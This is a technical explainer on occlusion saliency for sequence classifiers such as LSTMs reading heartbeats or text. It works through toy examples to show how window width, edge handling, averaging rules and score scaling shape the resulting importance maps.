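# Occlusion saliency for sequence classifiers and the choice of window width

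## How an occlusion map is made

Occlusion saliency is a method for finding which parts of an input a trained classifier relied on to classify it. The user hides one stretch of the input, runs the classifier again and notes how far the score for the class falls, then repeats this along the input until every part has been hidden. A large drop means the hidden stretch mattered. If the score barely changes, the classifier could do without that stretch, though it may still have used it when the full input was available.

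The method needs only outputs from the classifier. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* that it works even on a model that the user can only reach through someone else's server. The user must choose how much of the input to hide at a time. The Alan Turing Institute warns in its guide page *Occlusion Sensitivity* that too small a size may miss important features and too large a size may cover several relevant regions at once.

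### Sequence classifiers and their scores

A sequence classifier takes an ordered series of values and returns one label for the whole series. The series might be the voltage readings of a single heartbeat, with labels such as "normal" and "paced", or the words of a newsgroup post, with the topic as the label. The input is $x_1, \dots, x_T$, where $T$ is the number of time steps.

A recurrent neural network reads such a series one step at a time. It keeps a vector of numbers, the hidden state, and at every step it computes a new hidden state from the old one and the current input, using the same weights each time. Whatever the network still holds about step 3 when it reaches step 200 has to have survived 197 updates of that vector. Plain recurrent networks are bad at this. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a separate memory vector $c_t$ and a set of gates, which are numbers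 between 0 and 1 that the network works out afresh at each step:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory stays, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate content $g_t$ goes in, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory passes into the hidden state $h_t$.

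After the last step, the network computes the class score $s_c = v_c \cdot h_T + b_c$ for each class $c$, where $h_T$ is the final hidden state and $v_c$ and $b_c$ are the weight vector and constant for that class. A softmax, $p_c = e^{s_c} / \sum_{c'} e^{s_{c'}}$, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

An occlusion map can be computed from class scores or from softmax probabilities, and the two maps can look very different. Suppose two classes have scores of 10 and 0, so the softmax gives the leading class a probability of 0.99995. If hiding part of the sequence cuts the leading score to 5, the probability falls only to 0.993. That part would stand out on a map of class scores but barely show on a map of probabilities. From here on, "drop" means the class score on the intact input minus the class score with one window hidden.

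### What a saliency map is supposed to answer

Saliency is also called attribution, relevance or contribution. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines the task as assigning to every feature of one input its contribution to one output of the network. Arranged in the shape of the input, these contributions form an attribution map, usually shown as a heatmap over the picture or signal. A map for one heartbeat explains why the network labelled that heartbeat "paced", but we can't directly conclude anything from it about paced heartbeats in general.

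An LSTM can produce a classification at every time step, so one shortcut is to watch when the output changes as the signal comes in. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018) tried this on single heartbeats in *Techniques for visualizing LSTMs applied to electrocardiograms*. The resulting trace does not separate the inputs that changed the classification from those that merely came before. In all their heartbeat examples, the network switched to the correct class at the very last moment, so the trace did not show a cardiologist which part of the heartbeat was decisive.

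Saliency can also be computed from the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes when one input value changes by a tiny amount. Gradients take little compute, but they describe tiny changes, and the user usually wants to know the effect of a large one, such as removing a spike from the signal. Occlusion tests that effect directly. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) place it in a family of 26 methods that simulate the removal of features. They trace the idea back to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which finds what something contributes by comparing a case that has it with a case that lacks only it. In their scheme, three choices define each method: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the measurements as one value per feature. Window width is part of the first choice, since a window removes neighbouring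 steps together whether or not they belong together.

### From a grey square to a gap in a heartbeat

The method comes from image recognition. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether their classifier was locating the object in a photograph or just using the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image, recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, and plotted the results as a map.

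Zeiler and Fergus showed three test images. In one, a Pomeranian appears with a ball. Covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "pomeranian", and the network predicted "tennis ball" when the ball was still visible. Zeiler and Fergus also looked at the most active feature map in the network's top convolutional layer. In a picture of a car, that feature map responded to the text on the bodywork, but the classification depended most on the wheel. In a picture of people and a dog, it responded to the faces, but the classification depended on the dog. The occlusion maps thus showed that the most active feature map need not respond to the part of the input that determines the classification.

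The method needs little change for a time series. A run of consecutive time steps replaces the grey square, and a constant value replaces the grey. Researchers had already done something similar with text. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, cite work from 2016 that replaces words with a neutral baseline and a variant from 2017 that deletes them, which also shortens the sequence. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby extended the technique to LSTMs that read continuous signals. They used electrocardiograms and handwritten digits, which the network reads pixel by pixel, line after line, as a sequence of 784 values, and they found it hard to set the width of the occluded run.

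The method has changed little since. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) describes sliding a 50-sample window along each channel of a brain-wave recording in steps of 25 samples, setting the values inside the window to zero, and measuring how much the probability of the target class falls.

### The procedure, step by step

In full, with window width $w$ and replacement value $k$:

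1. Run the classifier on the intact input and record the class score.
2. Overwrite steps $t$ to $t+w-1$ with $k$, leave every other step alone, and run the classifier again.
3. Subtract the new score from the intact one. This is the drop for the window that starts at $t$.
4. Move the window by the stride and repeat, until the window has passed over the whole sequence.
5. Gather the drops into one importance value per time step. These values form the occlusion map.

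Common choices for $k$ are zero and the mean of the signal, and both can cause problems. A drop can also be negative, meaning that the class score rises when part of the input is hidden. In MathWorks' MATLAB example *Understand Network Predictions Using Occlusion*, a network labels a photograph of a poodle-spaniel cross "miniature poodle" with a score of only 23%. Hiding the head, back or ears lowers that score, while hiding the mouth or legs raises it. A separate map shows the mouth as evidence for "Tibetan terrier". Taking absolute values before averaging, as the 2026 EEG study does, gives evidence for and against the class the same sign.

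A small artificial classifier makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Its input has 20 time steps. Steps 8 to 13 carry the evidence for the class, and the class score is

$$s = \min(1,\; n/3)$$

where $n$ is the number of evidence steps still visible. On the intact input $n = 6$ and the score is 1. It stays at 1 as long as any three of the six remain. The classifier thus has twice the evidence it needs, a situation that goes by the name of redundant evidence.

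Now slide a window of width 4 along it, one step at a time.

| Window starts at | Evidence steps it hides | Still visible | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or earlier | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 8, 9 or 10 | 4 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 11 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 13 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 14 or later | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Only the windows that start at steps 8, 9 and 10 produce a drop, because only they leave fewer than three evidence steps visible. The windows that start at steps 7 and 11 each hide half of the evidence, but the drop for each is exactly zero.

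The stride determines how many of these windows the user sees. With a stride of 4, the windows no longer overlap, and the map depends on where the first one starts. If it starts at step 1, the third window covers steps 9 to 12 and gives a drop of 1/3. If it starts at step 3, one window covers steps 7 to 10 and the next covers steps 11 to 14. Each hides three evidence steps and leaves three, so the map is zero everywhere, even though the classifier and width are the same. A stride of 1 removes this dependence on the starting position, so the rest of the arithmetic assumes it.

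### The ends of the sequence

In the middle of a sequence every time step falls inside $w$ different windows. At the ends that fails. If the first window starts at step 1, then step 1 sits in that window and no other, step 2 sits in two windows, and so on. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby deal with this by shortening the windows at both ends, so that each step disappears equally often. In practice the window has to begin outside the sequence, with only its last step touching step 1, and to slide on until only its first step touches step $T$. For the toy classifier at width 4 the windows cover step 1 alone, then steps 1–2, then 1–3, then 1–4, and after that full windows until 17–20, then 18–20, 19–20 and finally step 20. That makes

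$$T + w - 1 = 20 + 4 - 1 = 23$$

runs, plus the one on the intact input, and every step goes missing in exactly four of them.

Their notation does not quite match this. They let the start of the window range from 1 to $T$, which on its own would hide step 1 only once. Read strictly, their subscript also spans $w+1$ steps instead of $w$. These look like slips of notation, since the stated aim is clear, but anyone who codes the formula as printed will get a different map. One of the differences is serious, as explained below with the gathering rules.

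Software packages handle the edges of the input in other ways. Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, places the first window at the beginning of the sequence. Its source code shows that it makes $T - w + 1$ runs at stride 1, which is 17 for the toy example. The final window can extend past the end only at longer strides, and Captum then clips it. For images, MathWorks' *occlusionSensitivity* function can either clip masks at the edges, with the first mask centred on the corner of the image, or use only full-size masks and discard any that would extend past the edge. MathWorks suggests full-size masks for inputs such as word sequences, so that every run hides the same number of words.

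Clipping gives every step the same number of runs, but the runs near the ends hide less. Using only full-size windows hides the same amount in every run, but the outermost steps then depend on very few runs. Both methods give the same result for evidence in the middle of the sequence. They differ if the toy's six evidence steps, which the classifier treats alike, are moved to steps 1 to 6 and the drops are averaged over the windows that contain each step. With clipped windows, the map keeps its old shape and peaks at 0.25 on steps 3 and 4. With only full-size windows, the first three steps all get 0.33, because every window that contains them hides four evidence steps, and the values fall from step 4 on.

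### Two ways to gather the drops

Zeiler and Fergus's map has one value for each position of the grey square. The MathWorks function also produces one value per position, and can then enlarge the coarse map to the size of the image by interpolation. Assigning a value to each time step, however, requires a rule for combining the results from the several windows that contain it.

The obvious rule is to average. The importance of step $t$ is the mean drop over all windows that contain it:

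$$M_t = \frac{1}{w} \sum_{j \text{ hides } t} (s_0 - s_j)$$

with $s_0$ the intact score and $s_j$ the score in run $j$. Poerner and colleagues use this rule for words, averaging over every run of $N$ neighbouring words that includes the word in question, and Captum averages in the same way.

Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby do something that looks quite different. They never compute a drop. Every time step has a running total, and after each run they add the class score to the totals of all steps that were visible in that run:

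$$V_t = \sum_{j \text{ shows } t} s_j$$

An important step ends up with a high total because the runs with low scores are the ones in which that step was missing, and its total excludes those runs.

The two rules give the same map. Let $S$ be the sum of the scores over all the runs with a hidden window. A step is either visible or hidden in each run, so

$$V_t = S - \sum_{j \text{ hides } t} s_j .$$

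Each step goes missing in exactly $w$ runs, and the definition of $M_t$ rearranges to

$$\sum_{j \text{ hides } t} s_j = w s_0 - w M_t .$$

Put this into the line above and

$$V_t = (S - w s_0) + w M_t .$$

The bracket does not depend on $t$. The sum of visible scores is therefore a constant plus $w$ times the mean drop, and once both maps have been stretched to run from 0 to 1, the constant and the factor both vanish. For the toy at width 4, $S = 22$ (23 runs, three of which lose a third of a point), so the constant is $22 - 4 = 18$:

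| Step | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows with a drop, out of 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean drop | 0 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Sum of visible scores | 18 | 18.33 | 18.67 | 19 | 19 | 18.67 | 18.33 | 18 |
| Either one, scaled to 0–1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

At this width the map succeeds: it peaks on steps 10 and 11 and happens to cover exactly the six evidence steps. But its slope comes from the way the windows overlap, not from the classifier, which treats steps 8 and 10 alike because any three of the six evidence steps are enough. The map gives step 10 three times the importance of step 8 because three of the windows that produce a drop contain step 10 and only one contains step 8.

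The proof requires the equal count at the ends. Without it, the sum of visible scores can be badly wrong. Suppose the window's start moves from 1 to 20, as in the printed formula, and the window is clipped only at the far end. This gives 20 runs with a total score of 19. Step 1 is hidden in one run, so its sum is $19 - 1 = 18$. Step 10 is hidden in four runs, which score 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 2/3, so its sum is $19 - 3 = 16$. Most steps with no evidence get 15. After scaling, step 1 has an importance of 1 and the true peak has an importance of 0.33. Step 1 ranks higher only because fewer windows cover it. The mean drop divides by the number of windows that contain the step, so it gives step 1 its correct value of zero under either edge rule. This is a good reason to average drops when writing your own code.

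The sum of visible scores, $V_t$, is similar to the better-known importance score in *RISE* (2018), a method for images. RISE dims pixels in random combinations and defines a pixel's importance as the expected score over the masks that leave it visible. The corresponding average for a sliding window is $V_t$ divided by the number of runs in which step $t$ was visible, which is the same for all steps under the equal-count rule. In the scheme of Covert and colleagues, occlusion and RISE both set features to zero and examine the prediction, but occlusion summarises the effect of removing one feature at a time, while RISE takes the mean prediction when the feature is included. By the algebra above, this difference disappears for windows of fixed width that slide over every position.

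### What the 0-to-1 scaling throws away

Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby scale every map from zero to one before they lay it over the signal. They more or less have to do this with the sum of visible scores, because readers can't interpret the raw totals (18 to 19 in the toy example), but the scaling discards the size of the effect.

If the toy classifier's score is changed to $0.99 + 0.01 \cdot \min(1, n/3)$, hiding all of the evidence lowers it by only 0.01. The largest drop at width 4 is 1/300, and the mean drop peaks at 0.0025. Yet once scaled to 0–1, the map is identical to the one in the table, including the bright band. It suggests that the decision depends strongly on steps 8 to 13, when for practical purposes it does not depend on them. When no window has much effect, the same scaling makes numerical noise look like features.

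Scaling each map to its own maximum is especially misleading when comparing window widths. If a narrow window moved the score by a thousandth and a wide one moved it by half, the two scaled maps will still have equally bright peaks. Readers can no longer see how little the narrow window changed the score, which would have given them reason to distrust its map.

Scaling can also move the zero point. If the mean drops run from −0.1 to 0.3, a step whose removal has no effect lands at 0.25 on the scaled map, and a value of 0 means that hiding the step helps the class. Other normalisations also hide the size of the drops. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) gives pseudocode that adds up relative drops, $1 - p^{M}/p$, where $p$ is the model's output on the intact image and $p^{M}$ its output with mask $M$ applied, and then divides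 the map by its total. Every map then sums to 1, whether the masks lowered the output a lot or hardly at all. A simple fix is to print the largest drop next to the map, in units of the class score.

### What it costs

Each window position needs its own pass through the classifier. François Fleuret, in his lecture slides *Visualizing the processing in the input*, puts the ideal number of passes for an image at the number of pixels, and calls the method computationally intensive for this reason. Sequences need fewer passes. The heartbeats in the LSTM study have 216 time steps, so a window of width 25 needs $216 + 25 - 1 = 240$ passes at stride 1. Widening the window adds few passes, but trying several widths multiplies the total. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby tried seven widths, from 2 to 50, which takes 1,632 passes for a single heartbeat.

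If the LSTM reads in one direction, each occluded run can start from the intact run's hidden state just before the window, since the input up to that point is unchanged. Averaged over all window positions, this saves roughly half of the steps. The runs are also independent of each other, so a graphics processor can process many at once, and Captum has a setting for how many to batch together.

On images, the stride has the largest effect on running time, because halving it quadruples the number of runs. Samek and colleagues timed occlusion with patches of 32 by 32 pixels and a stride of 16. On VGG-16, a standard image network, it produced 2.4 explanations per second, compared with 204.1 for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network once and shares it out among the inputs. On ResNet-50, a deeper network, the figures were 4.0 and 188.7. With these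 settings, an image 224 pixels wide has 169 patch positions if all the patches are full-size. At stride 1 it would have 37,249, and one image would take about a minute and a half at the same speed per run on VGG-16. Ancona and colleagues mention a more elaborate perturbation method that can take hours for a single image.

This is why coarse settings are common. By default, the MathWorks function uses a mask with sides of 20% of the input size and a stride of 10%, or about 45 and 22 pixels on a 224-pixel image. These defaults are set by the image size, regardless of the size of whatever the network is responding to.

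### Why nobody can look up the right answer

Choosing a window width would be easy if we knew which inputs the classifier had really used, because we could make maps at several widths and keep the one that matched. This ground truth is normally missing for a trained network. Samek and colleagues consider it generally impossible to collect, because an expert would have to understand how the network decides before writing down the correct explanation.

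The usual substitute is human judgement about which parts of the input are relevant. Poerner and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong. In a collection of newsgroup posts, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times, 11 of them in the electronics group, so a network trained to sort posts by topic will probably learn to treat the name as a sign of electronics. One of the explanation methods they tested marked "Kolstad" as relevant in a post from that group. The human annotator had reasonably left it unmarked, since a surname has nothing to do with electronics. The method is therefore wrong when scored against the annotator, even though it was probably right about what the network had learned.

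The same problem is more serious in medical data. Samek and colleagues describe small datasets of tissue images in which artefacts from poor image quality or careless annotation happen to correlate with the diagnosis, so a network may learn the artefact. In that situation, a user most needs a map that highlights regions where no pathologist would look. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby asked a cardiologist to help interpret their maps and reported that the salient regions fit medical theory well. This agreement is reassuring about the classifier if the maps are faithful, but it doesn't prove that they are, because a network may well separate heartbeats by something a cardiologist never uses. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby also say that their numerical measure, which checks how far the class score falls when the salient inputs are removed, would not detect that those inputs were clinically irrelevant.

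The toy classifier avoids this problem because its definition specifies which inputs affect its score. Even so, the phrase "the inputs the classifier used" is ambiguous. All six evidence steps count towards the score, but any three are enough for the decision. A map that marked only steps 8, 9 and 10 would therefore show sufficient evidence but omit half of the steps the classifier responds to. A trained LSTM has no such definition, so when a salient region is narrower or wider than expected, the map alone is not enough to determine whether the network or the window is responsible.

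## Why narrow windows miss features

When the window on the toy classifier shrinks from four steps to three, every drop in the map is zero, although steps 8 to 13 carry all of the evidence. Any three of these six steps are enough for the full score, and a window of width 3 always leaves at least three visible. All 22 runs at $w = 3$ therefore return a score of 1, as do all 21 runs at $w = 2$.

| Width | Most evidence steps one window hides | Still visible | Largest drop |
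|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

More generally, if any $m$ of $n$ evidence steps are enough for the full score, a window must hide at least $n - m + 1$ of them to lower the score, which is $6 - 3 + 1 = 4$ here. Even at width 4, the drop understates the evidence's total contribution. It is only a third of that total, because the two evidence steps still visible supply the other two thirds.

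### Redundant evidence

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe this problem with a two-input network whose output is in effect $\min(1, i_1 + i_2)$. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output at 1. They conclude that methods which perturb the input can underestimate features whose contribution to the output has saturated. Their examples of such methods include Zeiler and Fergus's grey square and a genomics technique that mutates a DNA sequence one position at a time, much like occlusion with $w = 1$.

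The output is flat at that point, so both gradients are zero and don't help. The paper's remedy, DeepLIFT, compares the network's activations on the actual input with those on a reference input, such as all zeros, and divides the whole difference in output among the inputs. In the two-input network, each input gets 0.5.

Shrikumar and colleagues, who raised the concern about saturation, also report a result that they think suggests it is uncommon on a dataset of handwritten digits. Plain gradients multiplied by the input did about as well there as integrated gradients, a method that copes with saturation by averaging gradients along a path from a blank image. This evidence is indirect because they did not run occlusion on the digits. Ancona and colleagues found a hint of the opposite in one image of a zero, with a different network. They compared deleting pixels in the order given by single-pixel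 occlusion with deleting them in the order given by integrated gradients. The occlusion ranking lowered the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the integrated gradients ranking had lowered it more. They explain that no single pixel in the middle of the digit matters much, but deleting several together does. The amount of redundancy therefore probably varies with the network and even with the image.

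### A drop as a sum of interactions

There is an exact way to say what a window can and cannot detect. Write $v(T)$ for the class score when only the steps in the set $T$ are visible and all others hold the replacement value. Then build up a term $I(S)$ for every set $S$ of steps, starting from the smallest:

$$I(\emptyset) = v(\emptyset), \qquad I(S) = v(S) - \sum_{R \subsetneq S} I(R).$$

A single step's term is what it adds when nothing else is visible. A pair's term is whatever the pair adds beyond its two single terms, and so on upwards. By construction, the score on the intact input is the sum of all the terms:

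$$s_0 = \sum_{S} I(S).$$

When a window hides the set $W$, only the terms whose sets lie entirely outside $W$ survive. Every other term disappears, even if the window touches just one of its members. The drop is therefore

$$D(W) = \sum_{S \cap W \neq \emptyset} I(S).$$

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) prove this formula for single inputs and for patches in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*. They interpret each term as an AND pattern, so the term for {eye, nose, mouth} contributes only if all three are visible. Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends. Deng and colleagues derive them with a Taylor expansion, which requires a smooth network, but the construction above uses only class scores and so holds for any classifier.

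The formula has too many terms to compute in full for a real input. The toy example's 20 steps have about a million subsets, and a heartbeat of 216 steps has around $10^{65}$. The formula is still useful for reasoning about cases, and two small ones explain most of how narrow windows behave.

### Either of two, both of two

Suppose a classifier gives a sequence a score of 1 or 0 based on two cues. One version gives a 1 when either cue is present, and the other only when both are.

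| | Either of two | Both of two |
|---|---|---|
| $I(\{1\})$ | 1 | 0 |
| $I(\{2\})$ | 1 | 0 |
| $I(\{1,2\})$ | −1 | 1 |
| Drop with cue 1 hidden | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |
| Drop with cue 2 hidden | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |
| Drop with both hidden | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |

With redundant cues the pair has a negative term, which corrects for the fact that the second cue adds nothing once the first is there. Hiding one cue removes its own +1 and the pair's −1 together, and the two cancel. The toy classifier does the same on a larger scale. Each evidence step has a term of 1/3, each group of four has −1/3, each group of five has +1 and the full six has −2, while pairs and triples have none. Step 8 belongs to ten of the groups of four and five of the groups of five, so its drop is

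$$\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{10}{3} + 5 - 2 = 0.$$

When the classifier needs both cues, covering either one with a window of width 1 removes the whole pair term and produces the full drop. A narrow window therefore misses redundant evidence but finds evidence that is jointly required, and counts it more than once. Here the two single drops add up to 2 for a score of 1. Deng and colleagues give the example of a scene classifier whose score for "study room" is 3 for a book plus 2 if book, desk and lamp all appear. With all three present, the score is 5. Removing only the book lowers it by 5, and removing only the desk or only the lamp lowers it by 2. These drops add up to 9 because the bonus of 2 is counted three times.

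The formula also gives a test. For two separate stretches $A$ and $B$,

$$D(A \cup B) = D(A) + D(B) - \sum_{S \text{ touches both}} I(S).$$

Hiding both stretches in one run shows how their evidence interacts. A joint drop larger than the sum of their separate drops means the evidence is at least partly redundant, while a smaller one means the classifier needs some of it jointly. In the toy example, hiding steps 8–10 or steps 11–13 alone gives a drop of 0, and hiding both gives a drop of 1.

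Ancona and colleagues effectively ran this comparison on trained networks. They removed random sets of $n$ features, using a hundred sets for each $n$ and input, and correlated the fall in the output with the sum of the drops from removing each feature alone. The correlation is perfect at $n = 1$ by definition. It declined as $n$ grew, both for image networks and for an LSTM that rates film reviews as positive or negative. A very shallow network on the same reviews was close to linear, and its single-word drops predicted the joint drop well at almost every $n$. Interactions clearly matter in the deeper networks, but a falling correlation can come from either redundancy or joint requirements. The random sets were also scattered over the input, whereas a window removes neighbouring features, so the result can't be used to estimate what a given width would miss.

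Statistical independence does not remove the problem either. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe occlusion as a one-sample estimate of the Shapley value, which averages what a feature adds over every order in which the features could appear. Occlusion measures only what it adds when all the others are already present. They write that the estimate is unbiased when the features inside the patch are independent of those outside. The "either of two" rule is a counterexample. Even if the two cues occur independently in the data, on an input that has both, each cue's Shapley value is 1/2 and its drop is still 0, because the redundancy comes from how the classifier combines its inputs.

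### Cues that lie far apart

The toy's evidence sits in one block, so a slightly wider window solves the problem. Suppose instead that three of the six evidence steps were at steps 3–5 and the other three at steps 16–18. A window would still have to hide four of them to lower the score, but the shortest run containing four would be 14 steps long, which is most of the sequence. Any narrower window would give a blank map.

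At $w = 14$ the map is no longer blank, but it is misleading. Three windows produce a drop, covering steps 3–16, 4–17 and 5–18. All three contain steps 5 to 16, so those twelve steps share the top value on the map, although ten of them carry no evidence. Steps 3 and 18, which do carry evidence, get a third of that value.

Narrow windows can miss features because a contiguous window can hide two cues together only if it also hides everything between them. Using two narrow windows at once would do better, but the number of runs grows quickly. For a heartbeat of 216 steps, a window of width 25 has 240 positions, which make 28,680 pairs. Even pairs are not enough if a cue appears three times and any one copy is sufficient for the prediction.

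Repeated cues of this kind are easy to find in sequence data, such as a long text in which several words each reveal the topic. Shrikumar and colleagues built a simulated DNA task in which each sequence of 200 letters contains up to three copies of a short motif at random places, and the network has to report whether the motif is present. If the network can answer from any one copy, its score would not drop when a window covers one of three. They did not try occlusion on this task, but with DeepLIFT they found that the motif's importance was spread over all the copies in a sequence.

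### Neighbours that carry the same information

Dense sampling creates redundancy between neighboring values. If one sample is missing from a sine wave with 48 samples per cycle, the average of the samples on either side differs from it by at most 0.9% of the wave's amplitude. A window of width 1 therefore hides almost no information. With nine consecutive samples missing, a straight line across the gap is off by up to 21% at the middle, and with 23 missing, nearly half a cycle, it can miss the peak entirely. A classifier that had learned the shape of such waves could estimate the missing values better than a straight line does.

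Whether the score falls depends on how the network uses those neighbours. If it checks whether the signal rises above some height anywhere near the peak, the next sample can still pass the check and the score stays up, as in the "either of two" case. If it averages over 25 samples, removing one reduces the effect by about a twenty-fifth. If it uses exactly one sample, a window of width 1 would show the full drop. Training is unlikely to produce such a network when the signal is noisy, because an average over several samples is more reliable.

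The leak becomes nearly complete if the replacement value is estimated from the surrounding values. Sarpong and Commey describe one such variant, prediction difference analysis, which fills the gap with values that are likely given the rest of the input. For a single step of a smooth signal, those values will be almost identical to the hidden one, so the drop in score will be close to zero even if the network reads only that step. Replacing the step with a constant avoids this, though the sudden jump to the constant may itself lower the score.

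### Drops too small to see

A narrow window may also miss a feature spread over many steps, because each step's effect is too small to stand out on the map. Suppose a feature of 25 steps adds 1 to the class score, 0.04 per step, with no interactions. Suppose also that hiding any single step elsewhere raises or lowers the score by about 0.05, since changing the input usually changes a trained network's output at least slightly. At $w = 1$, hiding a step of the feature then changes the score less than hiding a step elsewhere.

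Widening the window helps because the two grow at different rates. The feature's pieces all push in the same direction, so its drop grows in proportion to $w$. If the background effects have independent signs, they partly cancel and their typical size grows only with $\sqrt{w}$:

| Width | Drop over the feature | Typical background drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 1.8 |
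| 25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.0 |

Widening the window past 25 steps adds more background but no more of the feature, so the ratio falls again. In a smooth signal, neighbouring background effects often share a sign, so they cancel less and the gain from widening is smaller. Repeating the runs does not help because the classifier is deterministic and the same window gives the same drop each time.

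A thin feature and a redundant one look alike on the map alone. Ancona and colleagues occluded a photograph with grey squares of several sizes, and the main subject stood out only with the larger squares. Either explanation would fit that result. Hiding the whole stretch at once separates the two cases, because the resulting drop is roughly the sum of the small drops if the feature is thin and much larger if the evidence is redundant.

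### A saturated softmax

The remaining cause lies at the output. With two classes, the softmax probability depends only on the difference $d$ between their scores:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

| Score difference | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.9997 | 0.9933 | 0.8808 | 0.5 |

A window that cuts the logit difference from 8 to 5, more than a third, lowers the probability by only 0.006. Losing the next three points lowers it by 0.11, and losing the last two lowers it by 0.38. A map of probabilities therefore understates a window's effect most when the classifier is confident, and trained classifiers are confident about most of the inputs they get right.

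Shrikumar and colleagues recommend working with the layer before the softmax or sigmoid for a similar reason. In their example, a sigmoid output receives the sum of two inputs. With inputs of 50 and 0, hiding the first lowers the probability from 1 to 0.5. With inputs of 100 and 100, hiding the first leaves a sum of 100, so the probability stays at 1 to within rounding and the drop is zero, even though the hidden input is twice as strong. The inputs add before the sigmoid, but the sigmoid turns them into an "either of two" with a pair term of −0.5.

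Using class scores removes this cause but introduces a smaller problem. Occluding a window may lower all the class scores by the same amount, say from 10 and 2 to 7 and −1. The leading class's score drops by 3, but its lead over the other class is still 8. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the mean contribution over all classes, which here gives $3 - 3 = 0$.

An LSTM can also saturate before the class score, because its final hidden state contains the memory only as $\tanh(c_T)$, which never exceeds 1. Suppose two stretches of the signal each add 3 to one entry of the memory and the gates keep both contributions. Occluding one stretch removes half of the evidence but lowers the tanh only from $\tanh(6) = 0.99999$ to $\tanh(3) = 0.995$. That entry of the hidden state changes by half a percent, so a map of class scores also misses the stretch.

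## Why wide windows mark too much

Widening the window helps with most of these failures, but it also makes the map mark steps that the classifier does not use. For the simplest kind of classifier, we can work out the number of these extra steps just by counting windows.

### How one step colours its neighbours

Suppose the class score is a plain sum without interactions. Each visible step $i$ adds its own contribution $a_i$, and a hidden step adds nothing. The drop for a window is then the sum of the contributions inside it. Averaging the drops over the $w$ windows that contain step $t$ gives

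$$M_t = \frac{1}{w}\sum_i N(t,i)\, a_i ,$$

where $N(t,i)$ is the number of windows that contain both $t$ and $i$. A window that contains $t$ can start at any of $w$ positions. If step $i$ lies $|t-i|$ steps away, that many of these windows stop short of it. Hence

$$N(t,i) = \max(0,\; w-|t-i|), \qquad M_t = \sum_i a_i \,\max\!\left(0,\; 1-\frac{|t-i|}{w}\right).$$

Each contribution counts in full at its own step, and its weight falls linearly to zero at distance $w$. These triangular weights add up to $w$, so the map is $w$ times a weighted average of the true contributions. Scaling the map to 0–1 removes the factor of $w$ but leaves importance spread onto neighbouring steps, which is usually called smearing. At $w = 1$ there is no smearing, and the map is the list of contributions.

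If a single step carries all the evidence, a window of width 10 marks 19 steps, that step and nine on either side. Eleven of them reach at least half the peak saliency. A window of width 25, which van der Westhuizen and Lasenby used for heartbeats of 216 steps, would mark 49 steps, more than a fifth of the heartbeat.

Wide windows also spread saliency beyond longer features, but the effect is less noticeable. The table counts the steps whose saliency is at least half the peak, for a one-step feature and for a feature of ten equal steps.

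| Width | Steps marked for a one-step feature | Steps marked for a ten-step feature |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 20 | 21 | 22 |
| 40 | 41 | 42 |

When the window is at least as wide as the feature, the marked region is about as wide as the window. A band of 21 steps at width 20 therefore shows a user where the evidence lies, but almost nothing about how long it is. Sarpong and Commey argue that researchers should report a heatmap together with the assumptions behind it. For occlusion, the window width should appear next to the map, like the scale bar on a microscope image.

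The triangle comes from averaging the drops. A map in Zeiler and Fergus's style has one value per window position, so it shows a one-step feature as a flat block of $w$ positions, all at full height. *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on a gradient-based method for images, includes maps of this kind for masks from 10 to 90 pixels wide and describes 35 by 35 as a good trade-off between sharpness and smoothness. Smoothness is a weak reason to prefer a width, though, because at a short stride neighbouring windows hide mostly the same pixels, so their drops tend to be similar whatever the classifier has learned.

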